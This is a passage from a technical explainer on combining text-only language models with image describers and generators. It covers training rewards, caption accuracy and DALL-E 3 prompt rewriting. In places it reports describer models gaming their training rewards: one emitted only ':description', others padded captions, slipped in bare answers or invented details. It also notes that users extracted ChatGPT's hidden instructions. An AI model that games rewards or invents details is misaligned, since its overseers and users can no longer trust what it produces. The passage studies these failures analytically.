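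Gkountouras and Titov (2025), in *Clarification as Supervision*, measured how often a controller requests clarification. The controller was a text-only 32B model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and the 3B describer also had the question. The controller requested clarification on 41 percent of problems in MathVision and 50 percent in a subset of MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark. Allowing one clarification raised accuracy from 34.3 to 37.2 percent on MathVision and from 31.1 to 35.2 percent on the MathVerse subset. If the answers to all other problems stayed the same, accuracy rose by about 7 and 8 points on the problems where the controller requested clarification, so most requests didn't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

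When the describer was trained to anticipate these requests, the controller asked for clarification on only 29 and 30 percent of problems in the two benchmarks. Clarification raised the score by 1 point on MathVision but lowered it by 2.5 points on MathVerse, so extra text can also reduce performance.

### SeeingEye's shared record

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeeingEye*, replaced the free conversation with a record that the two models revise in turn. The describer is a 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL, and the controller is the text-only Qwen3-8B. A later version of *SeeingEye* includes an example with a campus map. The question is which café someone passes first on the way from a residence hall, Busey-Evans, to a sorority house, Alpha Chi Omega. Condensed and reworded, the record after the first round is:

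```json
{
  "global_caption": "Campus map. Busey-Evans: cells 5-6. Alpha Chi Omega: cell 11. Cafés east of Busey-Evans: Bene, Paradiso.",
  "confidence": "mid",
  "feedback": "How do the two cafés lie relative to each other?"
}
```

The describer fills in the first two fields, and the controller fills in the third. In the second round, the describer enlarges one part of the map and adds that both cafés are on the same street, with Caffè Bene further west. The route runs east, so the controller answers Caffè Bene.

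Zhang and colleagues call this a structured representation, but all the visual content is in a single text field, and the structure is mostly in the procedure. In each round, the describer takes up to three steps. At each step, it can inspect the image directly or call a text reader, a table reader or a cropping tool. The cropping tool divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid, has a VLM choose the relevant cells, and describes that region separately. In one case, the first description mentioned only a church building, but the crop revealed what the question was about, a poster of a person holding a dove.

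The controller then takes up to three steps of its own and can run Python for calculations. It is instructed to answer only if its confidence is at least 0.9, and otherwise to name the labels, regions or relations it needs. After three rounds it has to answer. Unlike in Be My Eyes, the describer must never answer, calculate or guess. It must copy text exactly, including blanks and typos.

### A small pair against a 32B model

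The paper compares this pair, with 11 billion parameters in total, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B:

| | MMMU | MMMU Pro, standard | MMMU Pro, vision | OCRBench v2 | MIA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeingEye (3B + 8B) | 60.78 | 44.62 | 33.33 | 33.99 | 84.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.56 | 32.93 | 28.77 | 33.49 | 89.60 |

The pair leads clearly on the first three benchmarks, which depend on knowledge and reasoning. It is level on OCRBench v2, which tests reading, and is behind on MIA-Bench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

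The pair's 9-point lead on MMMU nearly disappears in the paper's cost comparison, where the 32B model scores 60.67 as the best of three runs. Such a large rise is hard to explain by variation between complete runs. Zhang and colleagues may have counted a question as right if any of three attempts was right. That would overstate how well the 32B model performs for a user, who has no answer key to pick the right attempt. The pair cost an average of $0.0116 per question and the three runs cost $0.0123, so a single run of the 32B model would have cost about a third as much as the pair.

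Some of the baselines also look too low. The paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B 51.11 on MMMU and 23.60 on the standard set of MMMU Pro. Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the model, reports 58.6 and 41.0. The test setup may account for the first gap, because a separate run in vLLM's *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct* gave a similar score of 51.2. It explains the second gap less convincingly, because Huang and colleagues measured 39.8 on MMMU Pro for the same model.

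There is no score for Qwen3-8B without images either, so it's unclear how much of the pair's score depends on the image. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 54.8 on MMMU without images, more than the 32B VLM scored here with images.

The evidence that feedback rounds help is weaker than it first appears. On the vision set of MMMU Pro, the paper reports 34.21 percent with one round, 36.84 with two and 44.62 with three. But its main results give 33.33 percent for the full system on that set, which would mean feedback added nothing. The later version replaces the three-round score with 45.00, from a subset of 200 questions, but keeps the other two scores. Neither of those matches a whole number of correct answers out of 200, so they evidently come from a different set of questions.

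Using a larger controller made little difference. On MMMU's 150-question development set, accuracy was 52.67 percent with Qwen3-8B and 54.67 percent with Qwen3-14B, a difference of three questions.

### Which questions to ask

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, compared controllers with people who couldn't see the image either. Both asked a VLM questions, and it answered each one five times. They received one of the five answers and the number that agreed with it. The benchmark contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the VLM usually got wrong but that at least one person had solved by questioning it.

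People scored between 69 and 92 percent, depending on the VLM and the type of question. The strongest controller overall, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, scored between 49 and 68 percent with the researchers' own prompt. The choice of questions somewhat favours people, because the researchers removed every question that no human tester had solved, though different people took the final test.

People began 97 percent of conversations by asking for a general description, compared with 75 percent for the 122B model and 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, which more often began with a narrow question. Of Qwen2.5-7B's later questions, 23 percent only sought agreement ("So the answer is B?"), compared with 13 percent of people's.

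One question was how a woman's boots and jeans were positioned. When the person asked directly, the VLM first replied that the jeans were over the boots, then that the boots were over the jeans. The person stopped asking about overlap and asked what was near each item. The VLM replied that the boots were near a handbag and the jeans were near a beret and a sweater, so the person correctly concluded that the clothes were lying side by side. Two controllers also detected contradictions in the replies they received, but both relied on the replies with higher agreement and got the answer wrong.

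Restricting the questions has mixed effects. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) had the VLM answer only simple perceptual questions, such as whether an object is present, what colour it is or what a sign says, and refuse all others. They wanted to prevent shortcuts. In their example, a VLM sees scaffolding and wrongly answers that some men are assembling a building, whereas a controller has to ask what the men are doing.

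On SpuriVerse, a test built around such misleading cues, an untrained 7B controller scored 46.3 percent and the VLM alone scored 37.5 percent. But the VLM reached 47.4 percent when it reasoned step by step before answering. On SeedBench, a test with everyday scenes, the controller scored 68.9 percent and the VLM 75.3 percent. Simple questions evidently failed to draw out information that the VLM could use when it answered directly.

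A follow-up question also helps only if the VLM looks at the image again instead of relying on its earlier text. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests this by swapping the image after a VLM has reasoned about it, then telling the VLM to re-examine the image. Accuracy recovered when the instruction came as a new user turn, which is how controllers normally send follow-up questions.

### Calls, tokens and time

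If every message has m tokens and each model rereads the whole conversation before replying, then T exchanges of a question and a reply require

m · T(2T − 1)

tokens of rereading. That is m tokens for one exchange and 45m for five. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, and a shared record can keep it shorter. Even so, input accounted for 78 percent of SeeingEye's cost per question, compared with 26 percent for the 32B model.

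Asking for several replies to each question increases the number of VLM calls. With five replies per question, Nguyen and colleagues' 122B controller averaged 15 to 27 VLM calls per problem, depending on the dataset and the VLM. With a 7B controller on one GPU, a problem took about 2.4 seconds, compared with 0.19 to 0.25 seconds for the VLM alone.

The extra questioning is hardest to justify when the VLM is already reliable. In a small trial, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 85.2 percent alone on CVQA, a set of questions about different cultures, and 81.0 percent when the 122B model questioned it. On FigureQA, a chart benchmark where Gemini alone did badly, questioning raised the score from 37.8 to 68.6 percent.

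### Details the controller has no reason to suspect

A controller can ask only about things suggested by the user's question, the replies so far or its general knowledge. General knowledge of old heaters would lead it to ask about the cable. But if a mouse has built a nest behind the grille and no reply mentions it, the controller has little reason to ask about a nest.

An open question, such as "Is there anything unusual about the heater?", may reveal the nest. But it leaves the describer to choose what to mention, and the describer may see a few pale strands and leave them out as unimportant. Cropping has a similar weakness, because a model first has to decide which part of the image to examine more closely.

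Multiple-choice tests understate this problem because the language model can use the answer options to decide what to ask about. In the map example, the options included the names of both cafés. A user who asks whether a heater is safe doesn't list the possible faults.

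## Training the describer for its reader

A follow-up question helps only when the text-only model suspects that something is missing. Developers can also train the describer so that its first description is more likely to contain what that model needs. In Be My Eyes, the describer learned by imitating sample conversations. Reinforcement learning can train a describer without such examples. The describer writes descriptions, a separate text-only model (the reader) answers questions from them, and training makes the descriptions that led to right answers more likely.

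### One round of training

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek first applied to mathematical reasoning. For a describer, one round works like this:

1. The describer writes several descriptions of the same image, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The reader, which doesn't receive the image, answers one or more questions from each description.
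3. A program checks the answers and gives each description a reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. An update makes the better descriptions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The reader doesn't change.

If the reader answers N questions from description i, the reward and the group-relative advantage are

Rᵢ = (number of right answers) / N

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

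where R̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation.

Suppose a photo shows a launderette with five washing machines, the second from the left out of order. A wash costs £4, and a blue basket is on the floor. Four questions ask about these four facts, and the describer writes four descriptions:

| Description | Right answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A launderette with a row of washing machines." | 1 (a lucky guess) | 0.25 | −1.34 |
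| "Five washing machines. A wash costs £4." | 2 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| "Five washing machines, the second from the left out of order. A wash costs £4." | 3 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| The same, plus "A blue basket is on the floor, and a cat is asleep on a chair." | 4 | 1.00 | +1.34 |

The description mentions a cat that isn't in the photo. Because none of the questions is about animals, this error doesn't lower the reward, and the update makes the whole description more likely, including the cat.

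The size of the update depends on ρᵢ, the new probability of description i divided by its old one. Training maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ)

where "clip" keeps ρᵢ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, the fourth description earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20 percent, so a single group can't change the describer too much. If all four descriptions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the describer learns nothing from them.

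### CapRL and unknown questions

*Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) used an early form of this reward inside a single VLM, whose language component had to answer from the VLM's own caption. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a describer with a separate reader. The describer writes its captions without seeing the questions, so it has to cover whatever the reader may need.

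Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the multiple-choice questions, which were about photographs, charts and documents. Xing and colleagues kept a question only if the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. One wrong answer is weak evidence that a question needs the image, since a model guessing among four options will be wrong three-quarters of the time. The describer was trained from the same 3B model, and the filter had removed any question that model couldn't answer with the image, so training mostly taught the describer to write down details it could already make out.

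About 75,000 images remained. The reader was Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, and the software shuffled the answer options each time because the reader tended to pick options in certain positions. In a smaller trial with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions per image raised it only to 48.5.

Xing and colleagues evaluated the captions with Prism's protocol, again using a 3B reader. The table gives accuracy in percent.

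| Describer | ChartQA | InfoVQA | MMStar | MathVision | Mean of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 22.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 48.3 |
| CapRL-3B | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 23.4 | 48.3 |

The trained 3B model matched one 24 times its size. Training helped most on charts and infographics (InfoVQA) and hardly at all on competition mathematics, where the small reader probably couldn't solve many problems however good the description was.

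The reader in this test was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so the captions might have suited that reader in particular. Other results suggest the captions are better in general. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate evaluation on nine benchmarks, in which CapRL-3B scored 51.07 and the untrained model 45.77. Xing and colleagues also had CapRL-3B write new captions for a million images from an existing dataset. A VLM trained on the new captions averaged 59.9 percent on 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 percent for one trained on the originals.

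Describers quickly learned to exploit the simpler training method, in which a model grades each caption directly. One grader scored short captions higher, and the describer ended up writing only ":description". Another scored long captions higher, and the describer padded its captions with text unrelated to the image. Average accuracy was 38.4 percent with the first grader, lower than before training, and 42.5 percent with the second.

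### RAPID and known questions

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, trained a describer that receives the question. They first named the system RACRO, then renamed it RAPID for the ICLR 2026 version. They wanted to let developers replace the reader with a better one without retraining the describer.

After training, RAPID's reader receives a description tailored to the question and the describer's attempt at an answer. The reader is prompted to keep that answer unless it has enough evidence that the answer is wrong. Gou and colleagues withheld the attempted answer from the reader while training the describer to write descriptions. When they included it, the final score was 49.5 percent instead of 53.2, presumably because the reader could copy the answer and ignore the description.

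They trained on 38,870 questions from ViRL39K, with a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, and tested on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the describer and Qwen3-8B as the reader in the tests:

| Stage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Describer answers from the image, without a reader | 42.0 |
| Reader answers from the untrained describer's text | 47.5 |
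| After training the describer's attempted answers | 50.5 |
| After also training its descriptions with the reader-based reward | 52.2 |
| After adding a penalty for outputs with no description | 53.2 |

The reader-based reward and its penalty together account for 2.7 of the 11.2 points gained. About half the gain came from having a stronger model do the reasoning, before any training. The absolute scores may be slightly high, because Gou and colleagues reported the saved version of the describer with the highest average on these same benchmarks.

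People also preferred the trained descriptions. Four annotators compared 100 pairs of descriptions from the 3B describer, with and without the reader-based training. The majority chose the trained version in 62 pairs and the untrained one in 6, and the rest were tied.

Giving the describer the question helped only after training. Before training, the reader did better with ordinary captions than with question-conditioned ones, which Gou and colleagues attribute to the describer's extensive practice at writing ordinary captions. After training, question-conditioned captions scored 53.2 and question-blind ones 51.1. Rewards for question-blind captions fluctuated during training without a lasting rise. CapRL's question-blind captions did improve, perhaps because its questions asked about what an image shows. RAPID's questions are problems to solve, and a general caption may easily leave out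 a measurement needed for the solution.

### Changing the reader

Gou and colleagues paired their trained describers with several readers that had not been used in the training. The first column gives the original VLM's scores when it answers from the image.

| Describer | Original VLM | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.6 | 47.3 | 49.2 | 50.1 | – |
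| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.2 | 54.6 | 55.9 | – | 57.4 |

Scores rose with each stronger reader. With the 3B and 7B describers, the second reader upgrade added less than the first. For the 7B describer, moving from an 8B to a 14B reader added only 0.4 points. In a separate comparison, reader-based training helped stronger readers as much or more, so the describer hadn't merely learned to suit the reader it was trained with.

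The 7B describer reached its highest final accuracy, 53.2 percent, when trained with the DeepSeek-R1 model as its reader. It reached 51.9 percent with the weaker Qwen2.5-7B and 51.3 percent with the stronger Qwen3-8B. Descriptions averaged 153 tokens with Qwen3-8B and 654 with the R1 model. A strong reader can answer correctly from a few clues, so training may not reward the describer for including more.

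Gou and colleagues tested whether length explained the difference by rewarding the describer for descriptions of about 650 tokens while keeping Qwen3-8B as the training reader. They report a minor improvement, but the printed scores on all seven benchmarks are identical to those without the length reward. At least one set is probably a copying error, so we still don't know whether length explained the difference.

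Replacing the reader was cheap, but it didn't work as well as building vision into the newer language model. InternVL3.5-8B, a VLM built on Qwen3-8B, scored 60.3 on the same benchmarks, about 7 points more than the 7B describer with Qwen3-8B as its reader. Training the describer cost about $250 in rented computing time, and Gou and colleagues estimate that InternVL3.5-8B took more than 800 times as much computation. That estimate leaves out the computation used to make Qwen2.5-VL.

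### When the description contains the answer

CapRL's describer doesn't have the question, so it can't deliberately put the answer in its caption. RAPID gives its describer the question, and in early training runs a rapidly growing share of the describer's outputs were solutions with no description of the image. The reader copied the answer from these outputs, which earned the same reward as a good description.

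Gou and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.1 from the reward when the reader answered correctly but the output contained no description. A bare solution that leads to the right answer thus earns 0.9, while an honest description that leads to a wrong one earns 0. The effect depends on the rest of the group:

- With rewards of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the bare solution has an advantage of +0.89, and training still encourages it.
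- With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, its advantage is −1.73, and training strongly discourages it.

The penalty works well on questions for which the describer can already write useful descriptions. On harder questions, the describer can still get a higher reward for solving the problem than for describing the image.

The software asks the describer itself whether an output contains a description, with a few examples in the prompt. Gou and colleagues checked 400 outputs by hand after training and found 381 valid descriptions. The automatic check caught 14 of the 19 invalid outputs. One that it missed began with a line calling it a description of the image, then calculated the circumference of a circle as 25.12 cm. The researchers call the check highly accurate, which is fair for valid descriptions, but it missed about a quarter of the invalid ones.

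Evidence can't always be separated from the answer. If the question is what time a clock shows, "the hands point to 3:15" is both. Gou and colleagues also tried penalizing any output that contained part of the solution and concluded that this was too strict. But the seven scores they report for that test are identical to those from the length experiment, so they are poor evidence for or against that conclusion.

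### Is the description to blame?

When the reader answers incorrectly, the reward penalizes the description, even if the description was good and the reader made the mistake. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) addresses this problem in a single VLM that alternates between writing down what it perceives and reasoning about it. A "blindfolded reasoner" tries to answer from the written perception without seeing the image. The perception step earns a reward if this reasoner succeeds, even if the VLM's own reasoning then goes wrong. Otherwise, the method attributes the failure to the perception step.

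This assumes that most visual questions are fairly easy to reason about once the facts are known. Some evidence supports this. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify the mistakes of Qwen3-VL-8B on three sets of visual mathematics problems, and Haiku attributed 86.9 percent of them to perception. But readers also make mistakes, as Xu and Sankar's did. On hard problems, blaming the description for every wrong answer would sometimes penalize a good description.

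The method also penalizes perception text above a limit, for example 800 tokens, so the VLM can't pass the test by listing everything in the image. The paper acknowledges that some images, such as mazes, are hard to put into words, and the text needs to include only the facts required to answer the question. On its own, the blindfolded test would still reward text that contains the answer. The launderette's cat also wouldn't affect the result unless the question involved animals.

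### Invented details

The cat is an example of a problem Tang and colleagues observed in training. When they rewarded a describer only for helping a reader answer questions, its reward kept rising, but its captions became markedly less accurate in the later stages. The reward encouraged the describer to add detail and did not penalize it for inventing some.

They separate two qualities that the reader's score doesn't distinguish. If X is the set of facts in an image and Y the set of claims in its caption, then

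completeness = |X ∩ Y| / |X|

correctness = |X ∩ Y| / |Y|

where |X ∩ Y| is the number of claims that are true. Counting only the four facts in the questions, the launderette's fourth description has a completeness of 1. It makes five claims, one of them false, so its correctness is 0.8. The reader's reward measures something close to completeness.

By this standard, CapRL-3B was slightly less correct on average than the model it started from, at 66.91 percent compared with 67.77. Its score rose by about 2 points on charts and fell by about 3 on MME, a general test of perception.

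CCCaption rewards completeness and correctness separately. For completeness, a reader answers about ten questions per image, written by four different VLMs so that what one model misses matters less. For correctness, the system splits the caption into short claims and has a VLM check up to five of them against the image. The table shows how the describer, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored with each reward and with both on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images.

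| Training reward | Reader's accuracy (%) | Correctness of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 55.34 | 83.09 |

With the correctness reward alone, the describer made fewer mistakes, but its captions led to far fewer right answers. The completeness reward alone lowered both scores here, though it raised both on ChartQA. Only the two rewards together improved both scores on both benchmarks.

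The reader's average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 50.05 to 52.80 percent, slightly above the 52.26 for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Correctness rose by only 0.38 points, perhaps because the model that checks the claims is also Qwen3-VL-2B and could easily accept the describer's typical mistakes. The balance between the rewards is unclear. The paper's formula applies a weight of 0.05 to completeness, but the paper explains this weight by saying that hallucinations are rare, which would be a better reason for a low weight on correctness.

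*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) drops the reader and compares captions claim by claim. Gemini 3 Pro lists the differences between the describer's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and records which caption is wrong. The reference can be wrong too. If the two captions differ on D points, and E and E′ are the describer's and the reference's errors, all of equal weight, the paper's two alternative rewards simplify to

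relative reward = ½ − ½ · (E − E′) / D

describer-only reward = 1 − E / D

With four differences, one error by the describer and two by the reference, the rewards are 0.625 and 0.75. In practice, serious errors count for more than minor ones, and changing these weights shifts the balance between invented and missing facts. For a 32B describer trained with the relative reward, the averages per caption on 160 test images were:

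| Weights for minor, medium and serious errors | Invented facts | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

When Gemini instead gave each caption a single overall score, the describer invented fewer details by writing much shorter captions that left out more. ClaimDiff-RL also penalizes repetition and repeated hedging, such as "possibly" or "a cat or a dog", because a describer could otherwise avoid errors by never making a definite claim. It doesn't penalize a few hedges, so the describer can still mark uncertain details for the controller.

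The same Gemini model wrote the reference captions, served as the judge during training and counted the errors in the test, so the test may favour captions that suit that model's habits. Human experts reviewed about 300 of its judgements and agreed with 87 percent of them. Its error counts per caption correlated only moderately with GPT-5.2's, at 0.54 for invented facts and 0.33 for missing ones. The main results don't show how many more questions a text-only reader could answer from the improved captions.

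The best weights depend on how the controller will use the description. If the controller can ask follow-up questions, the heavier penalties on serious errors seem preferable, because it can ask for missing facts but has no warning when a fact is invented.

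## Making images through a prompt or through code

A text-only controller writes the prompt for an image generator but never sees the resulting image. The generator has to supply every visible detail that the prompt omits. For example, if a prompt describes a room without mentioning the colour of the floor, the generator still has to produce a floor of some colour.

### From the request to the file name

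Suppose the owner of an escaped tortoise asks the controller for a picture for a "lost" poster, with room at the bottom for a phone number. The controller writes a prompt such as "realistic photo of a tortoise on a lawn, evening light, lower third empty" and sends it to an image generator. The software shows the image to the owner and gives the controller a handle, `tortoise_01.png`.

Information is first lost before the generator starts. The owner wants neighbours to recognise the tortoise, which has a notch in its shell, but the request didn't mention the notch, so the controller can't include it. The controller also adds evening light that the owner didn't ask for.

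The generator then follows the prompt imperfectly. It has learned only roughly which positions a phrase such as "lower third" refers to, so the tortoise may cover part of the space for the phone number. It also has to choose a species, a shell pattern and a pose, so the tortoise may be convincing but won't look much like the missing one.

The handle contains no information about how the picture turned out, so the controller can report that the image is ready but can't tell whether the phone number will fit. If the owner then asks for the same tortoise facing left, a new prompt will probably produce a different animal, because the words could describe many different tortoises and the generator starts from new random noise.

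Let D be the picture the owner has in mind, R the request, P the prompt and X the image. If each step uses only the result of the one before, then

I(D; X) ≤ I(D; P) ≤ I(D; R)

The image can't contain more information about this owner's wishes than the request did. A better prompt can still improve the image, because generators follow some wordings better than others and a guess about what people usually want is often right.

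A photo of the tortoise avoids the limit, because the controller can pass the photo's handle, `gerald.jpg`, to an image-editing model. That model receives the shell pattern as pixels, so nobody has to describe it in words.

### DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT

In autumn 2023, OpenAI connected its image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. Users described what they wanted, and GPT-4 wrote the prompts. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) examined the data that passed between the browser and ChatGPT. GPT-4 turned a request for a posh pelican watching the Monaco Grand Prix into four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. Three of them included yachts, which Willison hadn't mentioned.

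GPT-4 sent its prompts in a tool call. This one is condensed:

```json
{
  "prompts": ["Photo of a Muppet pelican and walrus, both in bow ties..."],
  "size": "1024x1024",
  "seeds": [1379049893]
}
```

A seed is a number that determines the starting noise. Willison asked for the seed of an earlier picture, then for bow ties on both characters. GPT-4 repeated the old prompt almost word for word, added the bow ties and reused the seed. The new picture closely resembled the old one, though the boats changed and a top hat appeared. The call didn't include the earlier picture, so any consistency had to come from the wording and the seed.

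ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which users extracted, show that OpenAI also used prompt rewriting to enforce its policies. GPT-4 had to replace the name of any artist active in the past 100 years with three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium. It had to remove the names of public figures without comment, even if the user asked for an unchanged prompt.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives another reason for rewriting. When a prompt didn't specify what people looked like, DALL-E 3 disproportionately showed people who appeared white, female and young. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 specify more varied people. Early versions overdid this, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to nonhuman things. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning or go against a user's preferences.

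Users could read the final prompt by clicking on an image, and the API returned it in a field named `revised_prompt`. In an example from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the six-word request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" becomes an 86-word prompt that adds a sunset and Mount Rainier in the distance. Customers of Microsoft's Azure service couldn't turn the rewriting off. The `revised_prompt` field is especially useful to a text-only controller, which can read it to learn what prompt the generator received.

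### Why DALL-E 3 needed long prompts

The text that accompanies images on the web often describes them poorly. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, give the example of a photo of a bathtub whose text was an advertisement for a plumbing shop. They trained a captioning model to write long descriptions, then trained DALL-E 3 on a mix of 95 percent captions from that model and 5 percent original ones.

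A generator trained on long descriptions works best with long descriptions, but most users type short ones, so GPT-4 expanded the user's request. To measure the effect, Betker and colleagues used Drawbench, a set of difficult prompts. A version of GPT-4 that could take images judged whether each picture fitted the original, short prompt. The table gives the percentage of pictures it accepted.

| Generator | Short prompts | Expanded prompts | Gain |
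|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4 | 81.0 | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0 | 52.4 | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9 | 51.1 | 4.2 |

DALL-E 3 gained the most, as expected from its training. The scores are rough because the judge did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, including those that required counting.

Expanding a prompt can also clarify a confusing request. One Drawbench prompt describes someone "paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter". GPT-4 rewrote this as a scene in which a customer holds a gigantic coin and the cashier hands over a tiny pizza, so the prompt given to the image generator stated the sizes directly.

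The captioner's faults carried over to the generator. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, so DALL-E 3 often failed to draw a particular species. The newer captioners in CaptionQA were also weak on position, so a generator trained on such captions could easily have the same problem.

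### When rewriting works against the user

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested what happens when users know exactly which picture they want. The study, often called the Berkeley experiment, took place online in December 2023. The current version of the paper analyses 1,893 participants. (A news report by The Decoder gives 1,891, presumably from an earlier version.)

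Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to recreate it, using at least ten prompts. Those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of the $4 payment. The software randomly assigned each person to one of three systems:

- DALL-E 2
- DALL-E 3, with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts
- DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction to leave the prompts unchanged

Participants didn't know which system they had or that it might alter their prompts. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. They used the model CLIP to represent each image as a vector, then measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between that vector and the target's.

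The researchers also reran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3, without rewriting them, to separate the effect of the better generator from the effect of better prompts.

| Prompts and generator | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| Written for DALL-E 3, not rewritten | 0.0164 |
| Written for DALL-E 2, rerun on DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| Written for DALL-E 3, rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.0069 |

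The share of DALL-E 3's advantage that rewriting removed is

1 − 0.0069 / 0.0164 ≈ 0.58

or 58 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 76 percent. This doesn't mean that the images became 58 percent worse. The whole advantage was only 0.19 standard deviations, and participants with rewriting still did better than the DALL-E 2 group.

About half of DALL-E 3's advantage came from the generator itself and half from the participants, who wrote prompts 24 percent longer when they used it. Automatic rewriting was no substitute for the participants' own changes. Jahani and colleagues read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The hidden instruction didn't stop all rewriting in the comparison group, so automatic rewriting may do somewhat more harm than the study measured.

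The result is compatible with the gains on Drawbench because the two tests have different criteria. Drawbench's judge was told to ignore extra objects and accepted any picture that fitted the short prompt, so invented details did not count against a picture. In the Berkeley experiment, invented details could easily conflict with the target. If a rewrite adds four details and each independently has an even chance of matching the target, the chance that all four match is only 1 in 16.

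Hidden rewriting may also have made it harder for participants to learn from mistakes. Someone who saw an unwanted sunset couldn't tell whether the generator or GPT-4's rewritten prompt had added it, and the next rewrite might add something else.

Rewriting the prompt therefore suits a user who wants any cheerful picture of a tortoise better than one who has described a particular picture. So a controller can expand vague requests, leave precise ones mostly alone, and show the user the final prompt.

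### What replaced DALL-E 3

In March 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o's built-in image generation the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) reports that the model could use the text and images already in the conversation, so a character could keep the same appearance as the user refined the picture. OpenAI also reported that the model could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Azure retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026.

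The current version is ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the model keeps subjects from reference photos more recognisable and preserves earlier changes better over a series of edits. Users can also draw a rough sketch or attach a comment to a spot on the picture, which shows a position more directly than a sentence does.

Developers can still use a separate language model and generator. In OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, GPT-6 Astra calls GPT Image 2.5 as a tool. Prompt rewriting also continues. OpenAI's *Image generation* page for the tool itself, which uses slightly older models, gives the example request "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". It's unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt gives it to the otter, which may not be what the user intended, and makes both animals cute and friendly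 in a "heartwarming style", which the user didn't ask for.

Each generated image has an ID, which the language model can use to request an edit. The editor then receives the earlier image, whereas DALL-E 3 in Willison's tortoise example had only a similar prompt and the same seed. A text-only model can work the same way with any editing service that accepts a reference to an existing image, though it still can't see what the edit changed.

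Plain text-to-image tools remain common. On 2 December 2026, Vercel, which hosts web applications, added one to its MCP server. An agent sends a prompt, gets up to four images, and can then have another model score them.

OpenAI's guide still lists exact text placement, recurring characters and precise layouts as weaknesses of its generators. Better editing helps with recurring characters, but a controller that has to put an object in a particular place may need something more exact than a prose prompt.

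### Plans with boxes

Lian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-grounded Diffusion*, had a language model plan the layout before a generator drew anything. For a watercolour of an apple on a table in a living room, one of their example plans is, in condensed form:

```
Objects:    a wooden table  [65, 243, 344, 206]
            an apple        [206, 306, 81, 69]
Background: a watercolour of a living room
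Avoid:      (nothing)
```

The canvas is 512 pixels square, and each box gives the left edge, top edge, width and height. Every object has its own box, so four apples need four boxes. The background description omits these objects because the generator might otherwise draw them twice or in the wrong place.

The image generator was Stable Diffusion, which normally accepts only a text prompt. Lian and colleagues controlled it from outside, without further training:

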